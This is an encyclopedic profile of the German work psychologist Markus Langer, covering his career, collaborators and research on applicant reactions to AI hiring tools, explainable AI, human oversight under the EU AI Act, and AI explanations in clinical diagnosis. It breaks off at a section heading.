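# Markus Langer: his career and his research on people working with AI

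## From Saarbrücken to Freiburg: Langer's career and collaborators

Markus Langer is a German psychologist who studies how people work with AI systems, especially those that help one person make decisions about another, such as which applicant to invite or which treatment to give. He has been professor of work and organizational psychology at the University of Freiburg since February 2024. His university staff page, *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer*, lists his main interests as AI-based decision support, explainable AI, human oversight of AI, and the design of computer work around the people who do it.

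Work and organizational psychology is the study of how people behave, decide and fare at work, including how employers select staff. A researcher in the field might ask whether a job interview identifies the people who later do the job well, or whether rejected applicants think the procedure was fair. The same questions apply to software that ranks applicants, along with some new ones. Suppose a recruiter uses a program to sort two hundred applications from best to worst. The program is a form of decision support because it gives a recommendation or ranking to a person who makes the final decision. If the recruiter accepts the ranking where it is wrong, psychologists call that overreliance.

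Explainable AI, or XAI, refers to methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. For the recruiter, an explanation might be a list of the factors that lowered one applicant's ranking. These methods exist because many AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and often even the developer can't say why a system produced a particular output. People want explanations for different reasons. An applicant may want grounds to contest a rejection, while a developer wants to find a fault. Researchers use the term "stakeholders" for everyone with an interest in a system, including its users, regulators and the people it is used to evaluate. Explanations also affect trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance, and a persuasive explanation can raise trust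 in an untrustworthy system.

Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and can intervene in it to reduce its risks. Someone who watches the ranking program but cannot overrule it is not overseeing it in this sense.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The AI Act, a regulation that the EU published in July 2024, made human oversight of AI a legal matter in Europe. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires human oversight of these systems. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while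 it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. It must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and leaves others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

An employer that buys the ranking program must receive it in a form that enables the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

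- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it puts out;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

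A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, where software recognises people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

Several of these are demands on a person's mind, which makes them questions for a psychologist. An engineer can install a stop button, but whether a tired recruiter notices at the ninetieth application that the ranking has gone wrong depends on attention, knowledge and working conditions. Article 14 contains no test for any of these.

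The AI Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, the list that includes hiring. Texts from 2025 usually give the original date, 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July 2026 and postponed the start, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The duties for AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14; the European Commission flags every passage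 that was changed and flags none there. At the end of 2026 the article does not yet bind anyone, and companies have about a year to work out what effective oversight of a hiring system would look like.

### Posts since 2015

Langer's curriculum vitae at the University of Freiburg gives these posts:

| Dates | Post | University |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to July 2018 | Research associate and doctoral candidate | Saarland University, Saarbrücken |
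| July 2018 to January 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher | Saarland University |
| October 2019 to March 2020 | Visiting scholar | University of Minnesota |
| January to September 2023 | Assistant professor of psychology and digitalization | Marburg |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | Professor of work and organizational psychology | Göttingen |
| Since February 2024 | Professor of work and organizational psychology | Freiburg |

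Langer wrote his doctorate at Saarbrücken under the psychologist Cornelius König, on new technology in personnel selection. The thesis won the Dr. Eduard Martin Award in 2019 as the best in its faculty. As a postdoc, he continued to study how people react to algorithmic decisions and began working on explainable AI, in projects with computer scientists and philosophers.

Langer's half-year in Minnesota, during his postdoc, grew out of a chance meeting with the psychologist Richard Landers. They met in April 2016, while Langer was still a doctoral student, at a conference in Orlando, Florida, held by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the American association for his field. When Langer arrived in Minneapolis three years later, he planned to collect interview data through social media to build larger datasets on AI in job interviews, as the University of Minnesota told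 its psychology department at the time.

Some accounts omit Langer's four-month professorship in Göttingen and go straight from Marburg to Freiburg. The Göttingen post helps explain why *International bedeutendste Auszeichnung im Bereich Nachwuchswissenschaftler Psychologie* (2024), a press release from the German Psychological Society (DGPs), credits him with rising from junior professor to a permanent chair within a year. He started in Göttingen nine months after starting in Marburg, and in Freiburg thirteen months after.

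### Collaborators

Langer writes on his staff page that only interdisciplinary work can answer the central questions about how people and AI work together. He deliberately publishes in computer science outlets as well as psychology journals. He does much of this work with a fairly stable group of collaborators.

König studies how employers test and interview applicants, and Langer's first experiments built on his knowledge of personnel selection. The two still work together, and in 2026 they published on AI explanations in clinical decisions. Nadine Schlicker, also a psychologist, led the work on a model of how people judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Landers's research combines data science, computer science and the psychology of work. In 2021 he and Langer published a review of how people respond when algorithms make, or help make, decisions about them.

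Among the computer scientists, Holger Hermanns of Saarland University has been a co-author since at least 2021. He works on dependable software and has written with Langer on explanations, oversight and the law. Isabel Valera works on machine learning, including how to keep a model's decisions fair to different groups. Anna Maria Feit studies human-computer interaction and has experience designing interfaces, which here means the screens an overseer uses to see what a system is doing and to step in.

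Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz work in both philosophy and computer science. They address the conceptual questions of what "effective" means when a law requires effective oversight, and under what conditions a person can answer for a decision that a machine prepared. Sterz is the first author of the group's paper on effectiveness, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science and starts from the claim that oversight exists mainly to mitigate risk. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer at TU Dresden, and Philip Meinel, from the same university, also worked on the paper. In 2026, Lauber-Rönsberg and Meinel published a paper with Langer, Baum and Hermanns on how the AI Act defines an "AI system". The definition matters because Article 14 does not apply to programs outside it.

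Langer's group of collaborators has since grown. In the summer of 2025, he helped run a seminar on oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Landers, Baum and Feit all co-wrote Gaube and colleagues' *Keeping an eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseers and designers.

Some of Langer's research is not about AI decisions. In the *Vocal-Stress Diary* (2022), by Langer, König, Siegel and colleagues, 111 working adults reported their daily stressors for a week and recorded their voices each evening after work, according to HuffPost UK. They spoke faster and louder when the stressors were more intense, which The Independent reported as the clearest link between stressors and voice.

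### Awards

In 2024 the International Union of Psychological Science gave Langer its early-career award for applied research, which it presents once every four years. In its release, the DGPs calls the union's awards the most important international prizes in psychology. That description may be generous, since the DGPs belongs to the federation that nominated him, but the union does represent psychologists in more than 90 countries.

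In the same release, Langer recalled that people had told him more than once at the start of his career that interdisciplinary research on AI offered no real prospect of an academic career, because it was not really "psychological". He did not name them. The prize, he said, made him feel that such research had now arrived in psychology. Two years later, he and two colleagues published a short piece in *Nature Reviews Psychology* with a title calling for research on people and AI to be embedded in psychological theory.

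In 2023, Langer received an innovation prize from the work and organizational section of the German Psychological Society and a teaching prize at Marburg.

### Advice, media and the policy briefs

Langer also advises professional bodies and speaks to the public. In October 2024 the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations appointed him to its working group on digitalization. The group supports the federation's strategy and advises policymakers on issues involving both psychology and technology, according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Markus Langer has been appointed to the EFPA Ad-Hoc Working Group* (2024).

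Psychotherapy comes up often in this public work, although it is not his field of training. At a 2024 symposium of a German psychotherapists' association, he gave a talk on how AI is changing care. In the abstract, *Wie verändert Künstliche Intelligenz die Versorgung?* (2024), Langer asked whether AI would soon diagnose patients, plan therapy and even advise therapists on building a relationship with their patients, and he promised to cover both risks and opportunities. In the University of Freiburg's *New Possibilities for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that November, the press office paraphrased his view that people in medicine and psychotherapy need extensive training to control AI precisely, especially because AI is getting harder to recognise. He has also commented for journalists through Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert statements on science in the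 news. Its page *Prof. Dr. Markus Langer* lists contributions on an AI model meant to predict human behaviour and on the value of ChatGPT in psychotherapy. The ChatGPT contributions appear to date from 12 February 2025, based on the center's entry for a Freiburg colleague, *Dr. Lasse Sander*.

In November 2026, a series of nine policy briefs on the AI Act appeared with Langer as one of its ten editors. The others include Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, and Lauber-Rönsberg. The format, called the Policy Ultra-Brief, is an initiative from within the German Psychological Society. The society's call for an earlier series set a length of about 7,000 characters, or two to three pages (DGPs, 2025). According to idw's *Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz auf die Gesellschaft* (2026), the briefs are peer-reviewed and are for politicians and officials who have to turn the Act's abstract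 terms, such as transparency and human-centredness, into working practice.

Langer wrote the opening editorial with the other nine editors. Other people wrote the briefs that directly follow it. The series page, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists a brief by Benjamin Goecke and five co-authors on what psychological assessment can contribute to the Act. Benedikt Graf and Conny Antoni advise on managing information where people work with AI, and Paul Jäckel and Ralf Dohrenbusch cover the technical risks for expert witnesses. Thorben Jansen, Ute Mertens and Olaf Köller ask whether AI that marks exams really is a high risk. Tobias Rebholz and four colleagues examine the limits of transparency duties for general chatbots from the standpoint of the people affected.

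Langer gives his own opinion of the Act in *Human oversight of AI*, an article he wrote with Baum and Laux for the online psychology magazine In-Mind. They call the Act's way of mandating oversight "at best, empirically naïve". They object that the law relies on human overseers to reduce risk, despite what they consider thin evidence that this works, and neglects other things a human might add, such as a chance for the affected person to contest the decision. They do not accuse the drafters of forgetting overreliance, which Article 14 mentions by name. They argue that experts on how people use machines rarely had a central place in the discussion. They think amending Article 14 may be unrealistic. They want organisations to bring in such expertise early, decide first what the overseer is there to do, and then fit the system, the training and the working conditions to that job.

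## How people react to AI in hiring and in the courts

When Langer was a doctoral student at Saarland University, companies already sold software that could take over much of a job interview. Applicants using the American service HireVue recorded their answers on video without meeting anyone from the employer. By 2017 HireVue also had algorithms that scored the recordings on features such as smiling and pitch of voice. The German firm Precire had offered telephone interviews since 2012 in which software rated people by the words they used. Psychological research lagged behind, and a 2016 meta-analysis of two decades of studies on interviews held through technology dealt mostly with telephone and video calls in which a person still asked the questions. In his dissertation, *Investigating Technologically Advanced Job Interview Approaches* (2018), Langer asked what changes for applicants when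 software conducts or scores the interview.

Employers have a practical reason to care about applicants' reactions, because applicants who dislike a selection procedure may withdraw. Researchers usually ask applicants whether the procedure was fair, for instance whether it gave them a chance to show what they could do. Langer thought these questions missed something about the new technology, so he added two topics. One was privacy concerns, since applicants now send recordings of their faces and voices over the internet. The other was creepiness, which he defined as a negative feeling mixed with uncertainty about what they are dealing with. Nobody had a sound measure of creepiness, so he and his supervisor Cornelius König built a questionnaire. They tested it on American and German samples and then in a public place, where experimenters approached people by day or at night.

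Two further studies in the dissertation compared interview formats. Applicants liked recorded interviews less than live video calls, but raters gave the recorded applicants higher marks. An employer using both formats for the same job might therefore favour the recorded applicants. Langer then tested what he expected to be the next step, an interview led by a virtual character (a computer-animated figure that asks questions and responds to the answers). People reacted worse to it than to a video call with a human interviewer. In later work, he and his colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of social presence, the sense that another person is there.

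### Shorter answers and less deception

Langer, König and Hemsing (2020), in *Is anybody listening?*, tested whether applicants behave differently when they expect an interview to be evaluated automatically. They had 124 people, mostly German students, record spoken answers in an online practice interview. Beforehand, they told half of the participants that a human rater would evaluate the answers and the other half that the evaluation would be automatic. The interview was otherwise the same for everyone.

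The researchers studied impression management, the things people do to look good to an interviewer. It can be honest, such as drawing attention to a real achievement, or deceptive, such as claiming experience one does not have. After the interview, participants reported how much of each they had done. Those who expected automatic scoring reported less deception. They also gave shorter answers and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

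An interview with fewer lies should be a better guide to the applicant, but the measure of deception depends on people admitting to it, and shorter answers give the employer less to judge. Langer and colleagues describe a trade-off between honesty and applicants' reactions, and leave open whether automatic scoring makes an interview more valid overall.

Other researchers have since found that applicants change how they present themselves when they know AI is assessing them, according to PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026). More applicants now know this because New York City and other places require employers to tell job seekers when they use automated tools. PsyPost counts the EU AI Act among these disclosure laws, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to hiring.

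### What employers tell applicants

An earlier experiment from the dissertation had already cast doubt on the idea that telling people about a machine makes them trust it more. Langer and his colleagues gave some participants almost no information about an automated interview and others a detailed description. The description improved some reactions and worsened others. It mixed two kinds of information, so they could not tell which kind had made reactions worse.

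In *Spare me the details*, Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) separated process information from process justification. Process information describes what the software does, for example that it analyses eye movement, gestures, speech pauses and vocal pitch. Process justification gives reasons for using it, for example that it can infer personality traits that help to judge whether someone fits the job. They randomly assigned 124 German students to receive either kind, both or neither.

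The participants imagined that a company had invited them to an online interview with a virtual character, and they thought about how they would present themselves. Then they read the information for their group and watched a video of someone else's interview. In the video, the applicant grows nervous and cannot answer the second question. The virtual interviewer tells her that it has noticed her nervousness and that this is normal, and it tries to calm her. The researchers included this scene to show participants that the software was reading the applicant's behaviour and adapting to it.

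Each group had 31 members. Their average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality named:

| Rating | Neither | What it does | Why it is used | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Emotional creepiness (1 to 7) | 3.37 | 4.08 | 3.00 | 3.83 |
| Privacy concerns (1 to 7) | 4.38 | 5.07 | 4.49 | 4.85 |
| Transparency (1 to 5) | 2.84 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
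| Attractiveness of the employer (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.99 |

The clearest effect was that people found the interview creepier when they had read a description of what the software analyses, whether or not they had also read the reasons for the analysis. The group that received only the description had more privacy concerns than the other three groups, by a little under half a standard deviation. People who received only the reasons rated the interview as fairer than those who received the description, with or without reasons. People who rated the interview as fairer also tended to have a better opinion of the employer.

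Yet no kind of information made the employer more attractive than giving people almost none. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who had read nothing about voice and face analysis may not have thought about their privacy, and may have assumed that the company's software worked. The information also did not make the procedure seem more transparent. The group that received the most information gave the lowest transparency rating, although the differences could be due to chance, and people's answers to the two questions that measured transparency did not match very well.

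The data supported only two of the study's nine hypotheses, and a group of 31 is small. The texts also differed in more than one way. The justification told applicants that the program would try to calm them and treat them positively, so some of its benefit may have come from reassurance rather than reasons. The finding about creepiness is harder to dismiss, and it fits with another team's earlier finding that applicants judged automated interviews less fair after learning which of their features the software analysed.

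This result complicates the case for disclosure laws. Since January 2020, Illinois has required employers to be more open with applicants when AI evaluates their video interviews, and European data protection law also requires information about automated decisions. If the description puts applicants off, employers have a reason to say as little as they can, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be read as advice to do so. They conclude that lawmakers may have to compel disclosure, because companies would otherwise put their short-term interests first. Applicants who feel uneasy on learning that software analyses their faces may also have understood the situation correctly, so a rise in privacy concerns counts against disclosure only if the aim is to make people comfortable.

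### When the recruiter sees the ranking

Software that ranks applicants also changes the work of the person who chooses among them. Langer, König and Vivien Busch studied this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. Their 122 participants, most of them students, played hiring managers at a telecommunications company that needed sales managers. In each of five rounds, they chose one of six applicants, who introduced themselves in audio recordings of about a minute each. The researchers scripted the recordings so that each round had two strong, two middling and two weak applicants.

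One group worked without help. A second group received a ranking of the applicants as A, B or C before listening to them. The third listened first and made a provisional choice, then saw the same ranking and could change that choice. The ranking was always right, but nobody told the participants.

The ranking made surprisingly little difference to people's choices. Those who had it did slightly better in the first three rounds, but the gap was small enough to be chance. By the fourth round almost everyone was picking a strong applicant, so the task had become too easy to show any benefit. The ranking did not save a significant amount of time either, even for people who had it from the start. They may have listened to the recordings anyway to check a system they did not know.

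The timing of the recommendation did change how people felt about their work. Those who saw the ranking after making their own choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the other groups, and their confidence in their ability to select staff grew more. One likely reason is that the ranking agreed with their first choice in 84 percent of cases, so they usually received confirmation that they had chosen well. People who saw the ranking first could also have taken agreement as a sign of good judgment, but may have felt that they were only confirming the machine's answer.

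This is an argument for withholding a recommendation until the recruiter has formed a view, but it depends heavily on the recommendation being good. A less reliable system would sometimes contradict a correct choice, which the researchers thought might confuse people and lead them to abandon good decisions. A recruiter with two hundred applications would also have less time than the participants did, and be more tempted to skip the listening.

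Langer and his co-authors had also expected people to feel less responsible for a decision when the ranking came first, but they found no significant difference.

### Less responsibility with ChatGPT

Five years later, Langer did find a drop in felt responsibility, this time with a real AI system. In 2026 Kares, Hannig and Langer published two studies of people working with ChatGPT. In the first, 40 professional software developers completed a programming task with ChatGPT-4.0. Some received advice on how to word their requests (prompt engineering), and they performed worse than those who received none. In both groups, using ChatGPT was associated with less information processing, sense of control, enjoyment and felt responsibility.

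The second study followed 18 psychology graduate students for 13 weeks. While being trained to use ChatGPT, they did writing and data analysis tasks with and without it. ChatGPT made them faster. Together with the training, it improved their writing but not their data analysis. When they used it, they again processed less information and felt less in control and less responsible.

The difference from 2021 may be due to what the software did. Participants who received a ranking still had to listen to six recordings and choose a person, whereas ChatGPT can write the code or the text itself. This explanation is a guess, since the two pieces of research used different tasks, people and designs, but it fits Felix Kares's dissertation, *Understanding the AI responsibility gap* (2025), which Langer supervised. Kares argues that people hand responsibility to AI partly for psychological reasons, including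 how much control they feel they have and how far they engage with what the system produces. If so, a rule that names a responsible person would not by itself make that person feel responsible.

The 2026 work is closer to ordinary working life than most of the earlier research, although eighteen students is a very small sample and ChatGPT-4.0 was an old model by the time the paper appeared. Its participants used a product that people use at work, and the first study recruited professionals to do a task from their own trade. In the hiring experiments of 2020 and 2021, students played imagined roles or sat practice interviews, and the "system" that ranked applicants for the recruiters reproduced grades the researchers had assigned. Those experiments show how people responded to the idea of an automated evaluator before ChatGPT made such systems familiar. Applicants who now use language models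 every day might find a virtual interviewer less strange, or might have more specific reasons to distrust it.

### Who keeps the final say

Langer himself had raised the problem of imagined scenarios. In their review *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), he and Richard Landers warned that the field relied too heavily on vignettes, short written situations that participants read and then judge. People may react differently when a decision affects their own job. Some research since then has studied real applicants. A 2024 paper by Nelli Niemitz, Lucas Rietheimer, König and Langer used an actual hiring process and found that presenting interview questions on video had no effect on applicants' reactions, but it did not test AI scoring.

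The review is most useful for distinguishing automated decisions from augmented ones, a difference the word "AI" tends to hide. In an automated decision, the system decides; in an augmented one, it helps a person who keeps control of the outcome. For example, software automates a rejection if it turns down every applicant below a certain score, but augments the decision if a recruiter sees the score and then decides. Langer and Landers found that people react differently to the two, so a negative reaction to full automation is not evidence against decision support.

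They also distinguished people by their role in a decision. Most early research had looked at those who make decisions with an algorithm's help. The review turned to "second parties", the people the decisions are about, and "third parties", who only observe. A job applicant is a second party, and a friend who hears about the applicant's rejection and decides not to apply is a third party. Some second parties try to work out how the system decides, which could let them adapt their answers to it.

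In 2022 Langer, König, Caroline Back and Victoria Hemsing published a study comparing how trust in a human and in an automated system develops in light of unfair bias. A related study, *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, 2023), found that unfairness in personnel selection damaged trust whether it came from a human or a system. It also found that people trusted combined support from a human and a system about as much as support from a human alone, and more than support from a system alone.

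The finding suggests that employers can regain trust by adding a person, but it doesn't show that the combination of person and software deserves that trust. People may trust the combination more even if the person approves everything the software recommends. In his work on oversight, Langer took up the separate question of whether a human can detect unfair outputs.

### TITAN: language models in the German courts

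Almost all of this evidence comes from hiring, where applicants usually risk losing a job offer at worst, while in court the person affected by the decision may be a defendant. Since 2025 Langer has been part of TITAN ("Technological Intelligence for the Transformation, Automation, and User Orientation of the Judiciary"), a research network on the use of large language models in the German justice system. The project runs until 2028, according to the University of Freiburg, and the Daimler and Benz Foundation is paying about 1.5 million euros over three years. Anne Paschke, who works on public and digital law at the Technical University of Braunschweig, leads the network, which includes researchers from seven universities, Stanford among them.

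Language models are an obvious fit for courts because so much legal work is reading and writing. Some people in the justice system already use ChatGPT, but without coordination, according to the University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (2025). TITAN is meant to identify tasks where such software could relieve people of routine work, and to settle the legal conditions for using it. The network treats acceptance by judges, lawyers and court staff as a precondition.

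Langer leads the subproject on psychology. He asks how AI systems would have to be designed to improve working conditions in the justice system, and how to deal with excessive expectations and possible overconfidence in AI. The project is therefore not only about getting people to accept AI, since a judge who accepts a language model too readily is also a problem. The network will also study how responsible individuals feel. If judges respond to language models as the developers and students did to ChatGPT, a court could save time while the judge engages less with the case. But they may not respond that way, since judges have legal duties and professional habits that a student with a writing task does not.

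According to the Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Ladenburg Research Networks "TITAN"*, the researchers drew up a survey at one of the network's meetings on the conditions under which people in different jurisdictions would accept AI. Daniel Ho of Stanford also spoke there about AI in the courts of the United States, where the legal system works very differently. One concern was that developers often train models on texts from all over the world, so the law of one country can influence what a model produces about the law of another.

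In 2026 the law journal *MMR* published the results of the network's empirical study of AI use in the German justice system. Saarland University's *Research Network "TITAN"* lists sixteen authors, including Paschke and the criminal lawyer Dominik Brodowski. The first fifteen are in alphabetical order and Langer comes last, the place psychologists usually give to a study's senior researcher.

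## What explanations of AI decisions are for, and what they cost

The applicants in Langer's interview experiments read about the software before it assessed anyone. But a rejected applicant usually wants to know why the software gave her a low score. Computer scientists have developed many methods for explaining such decisions, but most papers introducing these methods did not test whether they helped anyone. Langer has worked on this problem in three projects. The first produced a theory of what explanations are supposed to achieve, the second studied explanations in eye clinics, and the third looks for explanations that people can act on.

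### Explainable Intelligent Systems

The first project began with teaching. In 2016 Saarland University offered a new course, "Ethics for Nerds", which Holger Hermanns, Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz had developed. Baum noticed that many of the things society wants from AI seemed to require that people understand it. He wanted to know whether that connection was real, and whether the methods of explainable AI could deliver what people expected of them, according to Saarland University's *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*

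The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research, with a planning grant in early 2019 and then about 1.5 million euros for three years. The philosopher Lena Kästner led the project, Explainable Intelligent Systems, and Langer took part as a psychologist. The other members were philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists at Saarland University, TU Dortmund and the University of Bayreuth. The team expected to finish in mid-2024, according to Saarland University's *Explainable Intelligent Systems*.

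The project's main theoretical result appeared in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021). They searched the research literature for the needs that explanations are meant to meet, found more than 100 publications, and listed 29 needs, including accuracy, privacy and legal compliance. They matched these needs to five groups of stakeholders: users, developers, deployers, regulators and "affected parties", the people a system's output is about.

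Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would help. Of the listed sources, 31 claimed that explanations would help with fairness but didn't test the claim, and three tested it.

Langer and his co-authors therefore set out what must happen for such a claim to be true. A method first has to produce information about the system. That information then has to help a person understand the system better, and the better understanding has to help with whatever the person needed. Context affects the last two steps. For example, a doctor in a hurry may learn nothing from an explanation she would understand if she had more time.

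In this model, every other benefit of explanations depends on understanding, which other researchers had often treated as one benefit among many. Experiments should therefore measure understanding. Asking people whether they understand is a poor measure, because they can be confident and mistaken. A better test is to have them predict what the system would do with a new case, or say when it is likely to fail.

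The model also distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can satisfy a need. Someone who wants a fair system wants it to be fair, and also wants to be able to tell whether it is. Explanations can always help with the second. They do not make an unfair system fair, although they may show a developer what to repair. The two can conflict when the need is trust, because a person who learns where a system tends to fail can better judge how far to trust it, but may trust it less as a result.

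#### One applicant and one regulator

Suppose an employer's software scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. One woman scores 62. An explanation method shows that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score by twelve points. She knows why she failed, and she can object that she spent those two years on parental leave. She still has no interview, but she can judge whether she was treated fairly.

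The same explanation, which covers one applicant's twelve points, is of little use to a regulator who wants to know whether the software puts women at a disadvantage in general. It is a local explanation, meaning that it covers a single output, which may not be representative of the rest. The regulator needs a global explanation, which describes how the system decides overall, often by approximating it with a simpler model. A global explanation would probably not help the applicant much, because it tends to be more complex and to require more background knowledge, and it might not show what went wrong in her case.

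Langer and colleagues expect this kind of mismatch. They suggest that affected parties will care more about fairness to individuals, and regulators more about fairness in general. They add that regulators may never use the system themselves. A developer or an experienced user might have to run the explanation method and explain the results to them, and would need to understand those results first.

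The employer has interests too. If applicants know exactly what lowers their score, some will rewrite their CVs to hide it, and the employer may no longer be able to use the score to identify suitable people. The model contains no rule for settling such conflicts. Langer and his co-authors leave the question of which needs deserve to be met to ethics and law.

The model is most useful when an explanation has failed, because researchers can use it to trace the failure to its cause. If the regulator still cannot judge the software, he may have misunderstood the information, or the method may have produced the wrong kind of information. If he can judge the software and finds it unfair, a better explanation will not help, and someone has to change the software.

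It is harder to assess as a theory. Its worked applications are hypothetical, and almost no experimental result would contradict it, because context can alter the effect of any explanation. It also does not specify which method to choose for which person, a task the paper describes as far too large for one publication.

### Ophthalmo-AI

The Ophthalmo-AI project gave doctors explanations of AI decisions. It aimed to develop software to help eye doctors diagnose and treat two retinal diseases, diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. The German research ministry funded the project from March 2021 to March 2024. The Fraunhofer Institute for Biomedical Engineering coordinated it, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built most of the AI. Eye clinics in Sulzbach and Münster supplied patient data and tested the prototypes, while the companies Heidelberg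 Engineering and LangTec worked on retinal images and patient records.

Saarland University's chair of work and organizational psychology handled the ethical, legal and social questions and evaluated prototypes with the clinics. Langer, who was still at Saarland for most of the project, is the last author of the clinical paper that followed. When the project began, the partners expected doctors and patients to find the system significantly more acceptable and trustworthy, according to Fraunhofer IBMT's *BMBF Joint Project Ophthalmo-AI Started* (2021).

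The first prototype graded diabetic retinopathy. A doctor loaded a photograph of the back of the eye, and the software assigned it to one of five levels of severity and displayed its estimated probability for each level. It explained the grade by marking up to five kinds of disease sign on the photograph. The doctor could also magnify any area or open a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

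Eye specialists praised these explanations when they saw the prototype at a project meeting in autumn 2022. But the central finding of the psychologists' evaluation at the Sulzbach clinic was that explanations did not have purely positive effects in every case or for every user, according to DFKI's *Schlussbericht zum Teilvorhaben Interaktives Maschinelles Lernen* (2024). Doctors could find them superfluous when a case was easy or they were already sure of their judgment, and reading them took time. The report does not give the number of doctors who took part or the amount of time they lost.

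In 2026 Tim Hunsicker, Langer and six co-authors published a paper on the subject in the journal *Human Factors*. König, in *Publikationen*, lists it as *Efficiency pitfalls of explainable AI in clinical diagnostic and treatment human-AI workflows*. The title mentions both diagnosis and treatment, and the project had built a prototype for each.

The treatment prototype was a dashboard that displayed the course of a patient's disease and recommended giving medication, only monitoring the eye, or ending treatment. It justified the recommendation with predicted changes in the patient's vision and retinal fluid. Most of the doctors who tried it at Sulzbach thought it clearly better than their existing system, but they distrusted the AI's predictions and its marking of retinal layers. DFKI attributes this distrust to unfamiliarity and to the doctors' inability to influence the models. If that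 is right, more explanation would not have solved the problem. DFKI expects longer use and a way to give feedback to help.

#### Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* reports an experiment in which 87 optometrists made decisions about urgent glaucoma referrals. They decided correctly in 51 percent of cases on their own and in 60 percent with AI, but explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations that a separate method generated after the AI had made its recommendation led the optometrists to follow more of its wrong recommendations. These results give little support to the usual hope that a doctor who sees the AI's reasons will notice when they are bad, and so accept its correct advice and reject its mistakes.

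The AI alone was right in 80 percent of cases, so the optometrists would have done better by always agreeing with it. Yet with explanations of this kind, they were also more easily misled by its errors. They needed to know which recommendations to doubt, and the explanations left them less certain about that.

The best evidence that explanations can help comes from skin cancer diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists judging images averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7 percent with explanations added. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

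This variation supports defenders of explainable AI, who can reply that explanations help some people with some tasks. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* makes a similar argument from an experiment with 22 physicians. The format of an explanation was linked to the physicians' mental effort and decision speed, but the researchers detected no effect on accuracy. They conclude that an explanation should suit the task, the user and the system's reliability rather than aim to be as complete as possible.

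Doctors' experience also seems to matter. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, a study of an eye infection, AI support improved the accuracy of inexperienced eye doctors more than that of experienced ones. It also slowed the inexperienced doctors down, but less so when the software added maps of the image areas behind its result. The Sulzbach doctors had complained of the opposite, that explanations took extra time. Without an explanation, inexperienced doctors may spend longer looking for the reason behind a diagnosis than they would spend reading one.

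The 2021 model predicts that the same explanation will affect people differently, so these mixed results are consistent with it. But they make it harder to decide whether a clinic should use explanations, since 20 of the 76 dermatologists would have been better off without them. Knowing that the effect varies only helps a clinic that can tell beforehand which doctors will benefit.

A 2026 study by Xuhai Xu and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* found that explanations made lay people more accurate at judging whether moles were cancerous, largely because they deferred to the AI, as HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports. Explanations from a large language model were especially persuasive. People who defer do well when the AI is right but miss its mistakes, and helping people catch mistakes was a large part of the reason for giving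 explanations.

The doctors in Ophthalmo-AI wanted to choose for themselves when to see an explanation and how much of it. That would save time on easy cases, and eye doctors are short of time. The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) recognised the danger of anchoring, or sticking too closely to a first suggestion, but worried that safeguards would make procedures longer. One weakness of explanations on request is that a doctor who is certain but wrong has little reason to ask for one.

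### Project A6: advice that people can follow

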